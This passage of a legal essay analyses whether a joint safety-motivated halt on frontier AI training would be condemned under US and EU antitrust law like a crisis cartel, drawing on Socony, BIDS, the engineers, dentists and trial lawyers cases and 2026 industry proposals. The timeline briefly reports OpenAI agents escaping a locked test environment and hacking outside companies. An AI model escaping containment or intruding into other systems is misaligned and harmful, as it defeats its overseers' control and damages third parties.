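# Is a Safety-Motivated Halt on Frontier AI Training Legally Different from a Crisis Cartel?

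## What is a crisis cartel, and what halt is compared with it?

A crisis cartel is an agreement among competitors to cut output or capacity in response to falling demand, overcapacity or losses. Courts and competition authorities in the United States and the European Union are deeply suspicious of such agreements, because customers generally pay more for less. During 2026, people who run or work for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly suggested that these companies might also need to slow down together, because the technology was becoming dangerous faster than anyone could make it safe.

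A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability level of the time. A joint training halt ("halt") is an agreement among competing frontier labs to stop training models above a stated capability level for a time. Like the members of a crisis cartel, the labs would be jointly restricting what they make. Whether courts should still treat a halt differently from a crisis cartel is a practical question for the labs' lawyers.

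### An agreement to idle plants

Suppose four companies make all the cement a region buys. Each owns five kilns, and each kiln can make half a million tonnes a year, for a total of 10 million tonnes. A building boom ends, and customers want only 6 million. Each company still gains by selling another tonne at any price above the cost of the fuel and labour needed to make it, so the price falls towards that cost and no company earns enough to pay for its kilns. The four managing directors meet and agree that each company will idle two kilns for two years. Supply falls to 6 million tonnes a year, the price recovers, and all four companies survive.

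Such an agreement is a crisis cartel. Many people would sympathize with its members' reasons, since without it there might have been bankruptcies, layoffs and perhaps eventually a single surviving producer. The producers also needed to act together, because a company that idled its kilns alone would have lost sales while its three rivals enjoyed the better price. But the low price that was ruining the producers benefited everyone who bought cement, and the agreement took that benefit away. The leading rulings, *Socony* in the United States (1940) and *BIDS* in the European Union (2008), both arose from industries with too much to sell.

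### How courts sort agreements among competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover many ordinary contracts, and the Supreme Court has long read it as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. A breach also requires an agreement between separate parties, so a company that independently decides to cut its output does not breach section 1.

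US courts first decide what kind of restraint an agreement is, which determines how closely they examine its effects and the reasons for it. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits to competition. The plaintiff must show substantial harm in a particular market. The defendants may respond with a benefit to competition, such as a new product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff may then argue that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit by less restrictive means.

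Under the per se rule, however, courts condemn a small group of agreements without any inquiry into their justification. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are ordinarily included too. The antitrust researcher Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about college football on television: "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". Even strong supporters of cooperation between companies share this worry. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the US antitrust agencies in 2026 that collaboration in AI can be good for competition, but still listed output restriction and "the suppression of innovation" among the harms to look for.

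Courts generally reserve the per se rule for naked restraints, meaning restrictions among competitors that are not part of any productive cooperation. Two companies that build a factory together, for example, may need to agree on how much it will produce. The four cement makers had no such joint project, so their agreement was a naked restraint. A court would not reach the second step, justification, and their evidence about bankruptcies would not help them. They could face criminal prosecution, and their customers could sue for three times their losses.

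The corresponding rule in the European Union is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". A restriction by object is an agreement harmful enough by nature that nobody has to prove its actual effects. Judges identify one by looking at the agreement's content, its objectives, and its legal and economic context. For any other agreement, the European Commission, or whoever brings the case, must show a restriction by effect by comparing the market with what it would have been without the agreement.

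Justification comes under the third paragraph. The Article 101(3) exemption permits a restrictive agreement if it meets four conditions, all of them together:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- Every restriction in the agreement is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
- The agreement does not enable the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

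The companies must prove all four conditions. Few succeed when the restriction is one by object, but EU law lets them try. The cement makers could argue before an EU court that idling kilns left their customers better off, whereas per se classification in the United States would rule out that defence. The order of the steps matters under both systems, because a consideration that is important as a justification may be irrelevant at classification. Much of the dispute over a training halt concerns the stage, if any, at which a safety motive becomes relevant.

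### What the labs would stop doing

A frontier model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and its outputs are nonsense at first. In a training run, the developer uses many specialised chips to process vast amounts of text, computer code and other data over weeks or months, gradually adjusting the parameters so that the outputs improve. The developer then trains the model further, for instance on problems with checkable answers and on examples of how it should behave. After that, the developer tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether to release it. Customers mostly become involved at release, when they pay to use the finished model through an app or connect their own software to it.

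Under a halt, the labs would start no new training runs above the stated level and might suspend those already under way. They would keep selling their existing models. They could also continue with smaller runs and with safety research, which is what most supporters want the extra time for.

The stated level could be an amount of computing power, or it could depend on tests of what a model can do. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme based on tests. When tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and the models meet set safety thresholds. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought that labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The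 survey statement did not mention an agreement between labs.

### How the idea took shape in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training for six months. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company's research institute reported that by May Claude, Anthropic's own AI, was producing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. They saw this as movement towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor, and thought people might lose control of that process. They made an offer on the company's behalf, writing that Anthropic would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading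 developers did the same and labs had systems for verifying that the others had really stopped.

Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They added that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a lab that continued in secret could take the lead. A single lab could pause immediately, but they thought this would mainly change which company was ahead. Felstead responded later that month that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement between rivals to hold back their products, and that a court that saw it as an output restriction would condemn it per se.

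In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked instead for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by outside bodies and for a government power to block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next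 day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 at the start of August.

The signatories wrote that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not call for a stop or pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI backed the letter as a company, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

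In early September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the labs themselves to work together. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), described coordinated initiatives to pace development as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". Elected officials were thus urging competitors to coordinate in ways that the companies' antitrust lawyers had reason to fear.

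On September 12, Amodei (2026) published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He proposed that labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also conceded that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

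Rival chief executives responded quickly. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right", and that Altman told his employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours, and suspects that the plan would protect the companies already in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but questions whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

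At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely. He instead proposed legislation that would require labs to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and take in outside evaluators. It would also limit the speed of development to keep AI from building its successors entirely by itself, and govern the pace of the frontier more generally. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports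 that he also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

The law treats these proposals quite differently. A delay that Anthropic or OpenAI chooses alone involves no agreement, so section 1 does not apply. Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress ordered the labs to stop at a certain level of capability, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Anthropic's conditional offer in June comes closest to a halt as defined here, since it depends on competitors stopping together. The coordination Amodei proposed in September is milder, but it raises a similar question because competitors who agree on how fast to improve their products are still agreeing about output.

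### The claimed differences

The case for treating a halt differently from a crisis cartel starts with motive. The cement makers wanted to rescue their own earnings, while the labs would be trying to prevent catastrophic harm, mostly to people who have no dealings with them.

It also depends on what the labs would restrain. Kilns make the product that customers buy, whereas a training run makes a model that is not yet on the market, and the labs would keep selling their existing models.

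A halt would also be temporary. It would end on a set date or once the labs had met agreed safety conditions, and the labs would then be free to compete again.

The opposing view is that a halt is an output restriction like any other, because companies that ought to compete would be agreeing to make less, and the next model is what they compete over. The cement makers could also say that they meant to save jobs, restricted only their kilns and would end the restriction after two years.

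## Why did the leading US and EU rulings set the reasons aside?

The cement makers' defence is old, and judges have had several chances to accept it. The leading American ruling concerned the oil industry during the Depression, and the leading European one, almost seventy years later, concerned the Irish beef industry. In both cases the producers had evidence of real trouble and could point to officials who wanted something done about it. The judges refused to let either affect how they classified the agreements. Unlike the oil companies, the beef producers could still argue their reasons at a later stage.

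### How the oil companies raised prices by buying gasoline

*United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* was a criminal case against companies that sold about 83 percent of the gasoline in ten Midwestern states. According to the majority opinion (Douglas, 1940), the industry's trouble began with too much crude oil. In 1930 drillers found the East Texas field, the largest discovered up to then, and at one point crude sold for 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Texas limited production, but many producers ignored the limits. Refiners who used this illegal "hot oil" could undercut those who used legal crude.

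This hurt the independent refiners, which owned no wells, pipelines or service stations. They had little storage, and if they shut down they risked losing their crude suppliers and regular customers. So they kept refining and sold the surplus, known as "distress" gasoline, for whatever price they could get, which pulled the market price down.

The federal government wanted higher prices too. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries adopt codes of fair competition with official approval, and the Secretary of the Interior administered the petroleum code. He told an industry committee that its task was to stabilize the industry "upon a profitable basis". The price of crude recovered to a dollar a barrel in September 1933, but gasoline prices did not keep up. Many independents that bought legal crude lost money, however efficient they were.

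In February 1935 a committee of oil executives agreed on a plan to deal with distress gasoline from about 17 independent refiners in the Mid-Continent field, centred on Oklahoma. These refiners were expected to produce 600 to 700 railway tank cars of it a month. Each major oil company would choose one or more of them as its "dancing partner" and buy that refiner's surplus. The companies signed no contract and set no penalty for dropping out. Every month the secretary of the refiners' trade association surveyed the surplus, the majors said how much they would buy, and a subcommittee looked for buyers for the rest. A companion scheme covered East Texas.

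The majors never agreed on what to charge their own customers, and the prosecution did not claim that they had. The majors committed to paying the refiners the "fair going market price", and 85 to 90 percent of their purchases were at or below the bottom of the published price range. One member of the subcommittee did recommend prices to the buyers that spring, raising them by a fraction of a cent each time. The scheme probably would have worked without these recommendations because of how the industry set its prices.

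According to the indictment, less than 5 percent of the gasoline sold in the Midwest went through the "spot" market, where refiners sold single lots for prompt delivery. But trade journals published spot prices daily, and about 80 percent or more of the majors' contracts with wholesalers tied the wholesale price to them. Service stations generally followed the prices that Standard Oil of Indiana posted, which Standard set by adding freight, taxes and 5½ cents to the spot price. A small surplus on the spot market could therefore depress prices across the region, and the majors could raise them all by buying the surplus.

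The purchases began on March 7, 1935. By early June the low spot quotation for third-grade gasoline had risen from 3½ cents a gallon to 4¾. By the middle of that month, the average service station price in 28 Midwestern cities, before tax, had risen by almost exactly the same amount, from 12.56 cents to 13.83. Growing demand and Congress's recent ban on interstate shipments of hot oil also contributed to the rise. Douglas noted that no witness at the trial tried to say how much of the increase came from the purchases.

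### Why the Supreme Court refused to hear the defence

The trial judge in Wisconsin told the jury that neither good intentions nor reasonable prices would excuse the defendants. The jury convicted 16 companies and 30 individuals. The judge then discharged some of them and ordered new trials for others, which left 12 companies, fined $5,000 each, and five individuals, fined $1,000 each. The court of appeals ordered a new trial because it thought the judge's instruction was wrong and the purchases were illegal only if they restrained trade unreasonably. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the convictions by 5 to 2.

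The defendants argued that distress gasoline had been destroying normal competition and that they had merely removed it. They said that refiners and wholesalers still bargained over each sale and that prices had only returned to a competitive level. Douglas replied that the majors had taken supply off the market to raise prices, and that buyers had paid more than they otherwise would have. It did not matter that some competition survived or that other causes had contributed to the rise.

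He then explained why the Court would not ask whether the old prices had been ruinous or the new ones fair. "Ruinous competition, financial disaster, evils of price cutting" had served as excuses for price-fixing throughout American history. If judges had to appraise such claims, every price-fixing trial would become an inquiry into what the product ought to cost. The Court had made the same argument in *Trenton Potteries*, a 1927 case against manufacturers with some 82 percent of the national market in vitreous pottery. Companies that can jointly set a reasonable price can also set an unreasonable one, and a price that is reasonable today may be unreasonable next year because costs and demand have changed. A court that approved a price would therefore have to keep checking it.

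Douglas also thought that only Congress, not judges, could make the exception. Congress had not accepted "genuine or fancied competitive abuses" as a justification for price-fixing, any more than it had accepted good intentions. Since even genuine abuses were no justification, better evidence of the crisis would not have helped the oil companies. At trial they had offered evidence about the state of the industry and the government's encouragement. The Supreme Court held that the judge had been right to exclude it so far as it concerned the scheme's purpose, because the reasonableness of the restraint was not at issue.

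The companies had real evidence of official encouragement. Charles Arnott, the Socony-Vacuum vice-president who led the effort, had discussed the purchases with the board that advised the Secretary of the Interior. He testified that the board seemed to think the programme sound and to hope that it would work. But the companies had not used the Recovery Act's procedure for obtaining immunity from the antitrust laws, although the Secretary had written to Arnott in April 1935 to remind him that such agreements needed specific approval. The Court held that officials who "winked at" the scheme could not confer immunity informally. Even a formal approval would have lapsed with the Act in June 1935, and the companies kept buying well into 1936.

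This part of the ruling bears directly on a training halt. In September 2026, state lawmakers encouraged the labs to coordinate, but encouragement from officials was not a defense for the oil companies.

In footnote 59 Douglas went further than the case required. The prosecution had to prove that Midwestern prices rose, but only because sales at the higher prices gave the Wisconsin court its jurisdiction. He wrote that companies break the law as soon as they agree to fix prices, even if they never act on the agreement, lack the power to carry it out, or make up only part of the trade. Whatever economic justification such agreements may have, the law "does not permit an inquiry into their reasonableness", because of the threat they pose to "the central nervous system of the economy".

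If a US court put a halt in the same class, the labs would be breaking the law as soon as they agreed to it. They could not defend themselves by arguing that they had not yet cancelled a training run, or that a large rival outside the agreement was still training.

Justice Roberts dissented, and Justice McReynolds joined him. Roberts thought the trial judge should have let the jury decide whether the purchases had any substantial tendency to restrain competition. He read the earlier cases as allowing companies to act together to remove a destructive practice, even if prices rose as a result, as long as they did not agree on a uniform price and remained free to compete.

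### The coal agency that the Court had allowed

Roberts could rely on a recent precedent, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appalachian Coals, Inc. v. United States* (1933), which concerned an industry in a similar state. There were too many mines, demand had weakened, and producers shipped coal that nobody had ordered, then sold it for whatever it would bring. In response, 137 competing producers set up one company to sell their coal. The company was to get the best prices it could, generally without consulting the producers, and to divide the orders among them if it could not sell everything.

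The government sued to stop the agency before it opened, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to do so. The producers mined 73 percent of the commercial coal in their immediate region, but they sold most of it elsewhere, where it competed with abundant coal from other fields. The Court saw no basis for concluding that competition would suffer. It did not hold that hard times excuse a cartel. It said that good intentions would not save an otherwise objectionable plan, but that knowing the producers' intent would help judges interpret the facts and predict the consequences. It also left the case open so that the government could renew its challenge if the agency proved harmful in practice.

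In *Socony*, Douglas wrote that the only essential thing the oil and coal cases had in common was destructive practices in the industry. The coal producers had not planned to fix prices in the market where consumers bought. Any effect on those prices was incidental, and it was also conjectural because their selling agency had not started work. The oil companies had set out to raise prices and had helped raise them.

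The distinction is somewhat strained. When 137 rivals let a single agent price their coal, it is hard to deny that they have agreed on price, and under footnote 59 it does not matter whether the members of a price-fixing agreement can control the market. Legal historians have struggled to reconcile the two decisions, and the usual explanation is that the Court gave in to the pressure of the Depression in 1933. A more charitable reading is that the coal agency was a real joint business. It was supposed to inspect the coal, advertise it, research better ways of burning it and check buyers' credit, and setting a price was part of selling the product.

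Neither reading helps the labs much. If the coal producers won because they faced so much outside competition, the labs have a weaker case, since a halt would achieve little unless most of the leading developers joined it, and that would leave less competition from outside. If the producers won because they were building something together, the labs would have trouble claiming the same, because a bare promise to stop training includes nothing like the producers' selling agency.

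### The Irish beef plan

The leading EU ruling on these agreements is the European Court of Justice's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), or *BIDS*. Irish beef processors had about 32 percent overcapacity, measured at peak throughput. Consultants expected this to cause heavy losses and eventually closures, but the industry had not yet felt much of the effect.

A 1998 study for the Irish government and the industry recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with the companies that remained compensating those that left. A task force set up by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions in 1999 and proposed a compensation fund. The processors were therefore carrying out something close to official advice.

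In 2002 the ten principal processors, with about 93 percent of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society. They planned to remove about 25 percent of processing capacity, or 420,000 cattle a year. Some processors, the "stayers", would pay the others, the "goers", to leave the industry. The stayers would lend the society the money and recover it through a levy on themselves of €2 for each animal up to a stayer's traditional volume and €11 for each animal beyond it. A stayer that traditionally slaughtered 50,000 cattle a year would owe €100,000 for that volume, and another €55,000 if it slaughtered 5,000 more.

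Each goer had to accept several restrictions:

- It would not compete with the stayers in Irish beef and veal processing for two years.
- It would decommission its plant or sell it outside the island of Ireland. Stayers could buy the equipment, but only as back-up or for spare parts.
- It would not use the land for beef or veal processing for five years.

The stayers remained free to set their own prices and output, and to add capacity.

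The society notified the plan to Ireland's Competition Authority, which sued in 2003 to block it. In 2006 the High Court dismissed the claim, holding that the plan did not fall under the prohibition but also did not meet the conditions for exemption. The Authority appealed, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether such an arrangement restricts competition by object or whether someone must first show that it has harmful effects.

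The processors argued for the second answer. They said their purpose was to make the industry more competitive, and that restriction by object should cover only obvious cases such as horizontal price-fixing. They argued that total output need not fall, because the stayers could still meet demand. They added that up to 90 percent of that demand came from outside Ireland, and that four large retailers had strong bargaining power within Ireland. They also cited earlier European decisions on capacity cuts in synthetic fibres and Dutch bricks.

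The key passage for a training halt is paragraph 21 of the judgment. The European Court of Justice began by saying that judges must pay close regard to the wording of an agreement and to the objectives it is intended to attain. It then supposed, in the processors' favour, that they had no subjective intention of restricting competition and only wanted to remedy a crisis in their sector. Under the first paragraph of the Article, "such considerations are irrelevant". An agreement may have a restrictive object even if it also pursues other legitimate objectives. The processors could raise matters of this kind only under the third paragraph, when seeking an exemption. (The judgment cites Article 81 of the EC Treaty, which became Article 101 in 2009.)

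The Court judged the plan by its objectives, which it worked out from the plan's terms and economic setting without asking what the processors had privately intended. The plan would encourage competitors to leave and would eliminate almost 75 percent of the excess capacity, so that the remaining companies could run their plants at an efficient scale and earn more. Without it, a processor that wanted better profits would have had to compete harder or merge with a rival. The Court thought the plan conflicted "patently" with the principle that each company must decide its market policy independently.

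Some of the individual terms restricted competition further. The €11 levy discouraged stayers from growing, and the restrictions on old plants kept newcomers from taking them over, which would have been much cheaper than building. Trstenjak (2008), who advised the Court in the case, made the point about the levy in *Opinion of Advocate General Trstenjak*. The Court also agreed with her that the time limits on the restrictions did not change the classification, though they might be relevant to an exemption.

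On the day of the judgment, the European Commission (2008) welcomed it as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions. Svetlicinii (2008), in *ECJ's Ruling in Beef Industry Case*, noted that the Court had made clear that restrictions by object go beyond the examples listed in the Treaty, and had confirmed that judges should apply the tests step by step. This step-by-step approach is why the processors' defence survived at all.

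The case then returned to Ireland, where the Supreme Court's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2009) sent the question of exemption back to the High Court on November 3. The society gave up its claim in early 2011, before the High Court had ruled again. The courts therefore never finally decided whether the processors' reasons were good enough, and the only court that had ruled on that question, in 2006, had decided it against them.

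### Excluding reasons and postponing them

Suppose several labs agree to a halt because tests suggest their next models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and customers sue them in the United States and the European Union. If the US court classifies the halt as illegal per se, the judge will not let the jury consider the test results as a justification, however alarming they are. The same rule applied to the oil companies' evidence about distress gasoline.

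Under the reasoning in *BIDS*, an EU court that classified the halt as a restriction by object would also disregard the labs' fears at that stage. But the labs could submit the same test results in support of an exemption. They might well lose, not least because it is uncertain how far protection from catastrophe counts as a benefit, but the court would consider the evidence before deciding.

The difference between the US and EU rulings comes largely from the legal texts. The Sherman Act has no equivalent of Article 101(3), so US judges who wanted to consider a crisis in a price-fixing case would have had to create an exception themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court left that to Congress. The European judges could be strict under Article 101(1) partly because Article 101(3) provides a second stage of review.

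Classification therefore matters much more for the labs in the United States, where a safety motive counts only if it keeps the halt out of the per se category. In the European Union, the labs could also argue that the halt falls under the Wouters exception, a 2002 doctrine that places some rules with a legitimate aim outside the prohibition. Neither the processors nor the Court addressed that doctrine in *BIDS*.

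### What neither court decided

The oil companies and the beef processors were protecting their own revenues. Douglas found that the majors' ultimate aim was to raise the price of the gasoline they sold. He said any other view would require believing that they were "engaged in a philanthropic endeavor", a phrase he took from the court of appeals. The European Court of Justice found that the beef plan was meant to improve the processors' profitability. Neither case involved companies that held back a product because they thought it would endanger the public.

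The oil case did involve one different public concern, the conservation of oil. Low crude prices threatened to close pumping wells that held about 40 percent of the country's known oil reserves, and an abandoned well was difficult or impossible to reopen. Douglas described this as background to failed defences and did not consider whether conservation could have justified an agreement. The case would have been a poor test of that question anyway, because crude had recovered to a dollar a barrel about a year and a half before the majors began their purchases.

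The labs can therefore argue that their case is still open. The rule in *Socony* applies to combinations formed "for the purpose and with the effect" of raising or otherwise controlling a price. The oil companies wanted higher prices because of their troubles, whereas the labs would say they did not want higher prices. How much this helps them depends on later US rulings about public-interest motives.

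But the reasoning in both judgments is broader than the facts of the cases. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the oil companies' justification mainly because judges could not keep checking whether a private restraint was still reasonable, and Congress had not asked them to. That objection would apply even to unselfish defendants, and a court would probably find the danger of an untrained model even harder to assess than the fair price of gasoline. The European judges referred to "other legitimate objectives" without limiting them to economic ones.

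The labs would also have some financial motive for a halt. It would spare each of them the cost of its next large training run and protect sales of its existing models from better ones. A plaintiff could portray that as much like the beef plan.

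## Can a safety motive change the US classification?

The strongest claimed difference between a halt and a crisis cartel is that the labs would be acting to protect other people. Engineers, dentists, criminal defence lawyers and universities have all told US judges before that they limited competition among themselves for the good of others. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had the most success with this argument, but it won only the right to a fuller hearing.

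### How intent counts

Judges take the basic rule on intent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918). The Board ran the world's leading grain market. Some of its 1,600 members bought grain "to arrive", meaning grain that was already on its way to Chicago or that the seller would ship there later. After each day's regular session, the Board held a short public session, known as the Call, for trading this grain. In 1906 it adopted a rule that members could bid for the grain only at the Call's closing price from the end of the Call until 9.30 the next business morning.

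The government sued in 1913. The Board replied that it had wanted to shorten its members' working hours and to end the control that four or five Chicago warehousemen had over this part of the trade. The trial judge struck that explanation from the record. On appeal, the government argued that an innocent motive cannot make a prohibited agreement lawful.

Justice Brandeis, writing for the Court, thought the judge should have kept the explanation. He said courts should look at the history of a restraint, the problem its makers saw and the purpose they had in mind. This was only to help judges understand the restraint and its likely effects, not because "a good intention will save an otherwise objectionable regulation or the reverse". The Court later repeated this point in the coal producers' case.

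The Board's case shows how that can work. A rule that freezes bids overnight looks like a buyers' cartel until one learns that it gave members a reason to bid at a public session. Before the rule, they had bid privately, and farmers and country dealers often did not know what their grain was worth. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule because of its effects. The rule applied to a small part of the grain for a small part of the day, did not appreciably affect general prices and brought more dealers into the trade. The government had not tried to prove that the rule harmed anyone.

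A safety motive could help the labs in the same limited way. It might persuade a judge that the labs would resume training once their models passed the agreed tests, which companies protecting their profits might be slow to do. But if the halt cut output by a large amount, the motive would not change that.

The labs would also need their motive to matter while the court is still choosing the test, because after *Socony* a defendant in a per se case cannot use its purpose as a justification. They could cite *Broadcast Music v. CBS*, a 1979 case about music licensing, in which the Court considered purpose in deciding whether to apply the per se rule, but only because purpose tends to show effect.

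### Engineers and public safety

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a defence much like the one the labs would make. The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics prohibited members from giving a client any price information that would let the client compare engineers before choosing one. Clients were supposed to choose an engineer by background and reputation, then negotiate the fee. If a client insisted on competing bids, the engineer had to withdraw.

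The Society argued that bidding endangered the public. Designing a sound and economical structure takes expensive testing and calculation, it said, so an engineer who had bid low to get the job would be tempted to do inferior work. The trial judge struck down the rule without deciding whether this was true. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether he should have examined the facts first, and held that he did not need to.

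Justice Stevens explained that the rule of reason concerns a restraint's effect on competition and, despite its name, does not admit every reasonable argument. Congress had already decided that competition is good policy, and anyone who thought their industry should be exempt had to persuade Congress. He called the safety defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

He also thought that the defence helped to prove the government's case. The ban could make engineers more careful only by keeping their fees up, so the Society was in effect admitting that it restrained price competition. The labs would have a similar difficulty, because a halt protects the public only if it substantially reduces frontier training. The more convincingly they argued that it did, the more clearly they would be describing a restriction of output. They could answer that a halt, unlike the engineers'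 ban, would not depend on higher prices to work. That is a real difference, but the halt would still delay better models for their customers.

The Society had asked for special treatment because engineers work on projects that can kill people, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused. It reasoned that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm if badly made, and that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An individual engineer could decline to quote a fee, an individual client could ignore price, and Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in roughly the way the Society preferred. None of this allowed the engineers to impose the same choice on every client in the country. By the same reasoning, a lab may stop training on its own but may not agree with its competitors that they will all stop.

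The ruling has a few gaps. Only five of the eight justices who took part joined this reasoning. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result but would have left open whether the rule of reason could ever take account of other benefits for professions. He would have rejected the ban as far too broad, because it applied even when a client had given several engineers complete information about the project. Stevens noted that courts had upheld some restrictions on how sellers market a product that were mainly meant to protect the public from harm, but only if the restrictions had no anticompetitive effect. A halt could hardly meet that condition.

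### Dentists and patient care

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) concerned a narrower restriction. Dental insurers wanted to pay only for the least expensive adequate treatment, and they asked dentists to send X-rays with their claims to check this. The Federation, a group of fewer than 100 dentists, forbade its members to send any. Its members included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson, Indiana, and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette, so insurers there could not get the X-rays.

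The Federation said it was protecting patients, because X-rays alone were not enough for a diagnosis and an insurer that relied on them might refuse to pay for treatment a patient needed.

The Court declined to apply the per se rule, which it had been slow to apply to the rules of professional associations and to practices whose economic impact was not immediately obvious. It still ruled unanimously against the dentists, because they had agreed to withhold a service that their customers wanted and could not point to any benefit to competition. Justice White rejected the patient-care argument because it assumed that customers who had the information they asked for would make "unwise and even dangerous choices", an assumption the Court had already refused to accept from the engineers.

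White also rejected the argument on the facts, because the Federation had produced no evidence that any patient had been harmed. This gives the labs a little room to argue, since the quality of the evidence would not matter if patient care could never count as a justification. The U.S. Department of Justice had told the Court that the case did not require a general ruling on such claims, because the dentists had offered no factual support for theirs. Labs whose tests showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen would have much better evidence, but they would still have to overcome White's first objection.

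### Lawyers for the poor

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) is the clearest ruling on altruistic motives. About 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly defended people who could not afford a lawyer. The District paid them $30 an hour for court time and $20 for other work. In August 1983 they agreed to refuse new cases from September 6 unless they got a substantial increase, and about 90 percent of them then refused. Within ten days, the officials who ran the criminal justice system thought it was about to collapse. The District raised the rate to $35 an hour for all work.

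The lawyers said that better pay would give their clients a better defence. The Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that the increase had improved representation, and that without the boycott rates would not have risen at least until Congress amended the federal law capping them. It still condemned the boycott under the per se rule. Justice Stevens wrote that judges should not assess "the social utility or political wisdom of price-fixing agreements".

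He added that the lawyers' immediate objective was to raise their own pay, "no matter how altruistic the motives". The labs could reply that theirs would be to stop dangerous training, and that any effect on prices would be incidental. This is probably their best way to distinguish the case. The difficulty is that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the lower court's statement that restricting supply is the essence of price-fixing, whether competitors agree on a price or on how much to produce.

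The lawyers also compared themselves to the Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. The Court had held in 1982 that the Constitution protected the nonviolent parts of that boycott. But those residents had sought no special advantage for themselves, and they were customers who did not stand to profit from weaker competition among the shops, whereas the lawyers were competitors who did. The lawyers' aim of getting a law passed did not help them either. The Court warned that companies could otherwise defend almost any output restriction as a way to "spur legislative action". That warning matters for labs that might hope a halt would push Congress into regulating them.

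### College athletes and the rule of reason

In the most recent of these rulings, *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), athletes challenged limits on what they could receive for playing college sport. The limits had been agreed by the members of the NCAA, the main governing body for college athletics in the United States. The NCAA argued that fans valued college sport partly because the players were amateurs. This was an argument about competition, because amateur sport gave viewers an alternative to professional games. The NCAA also argued that its rules served higher education, a social purpose beyond commerce.

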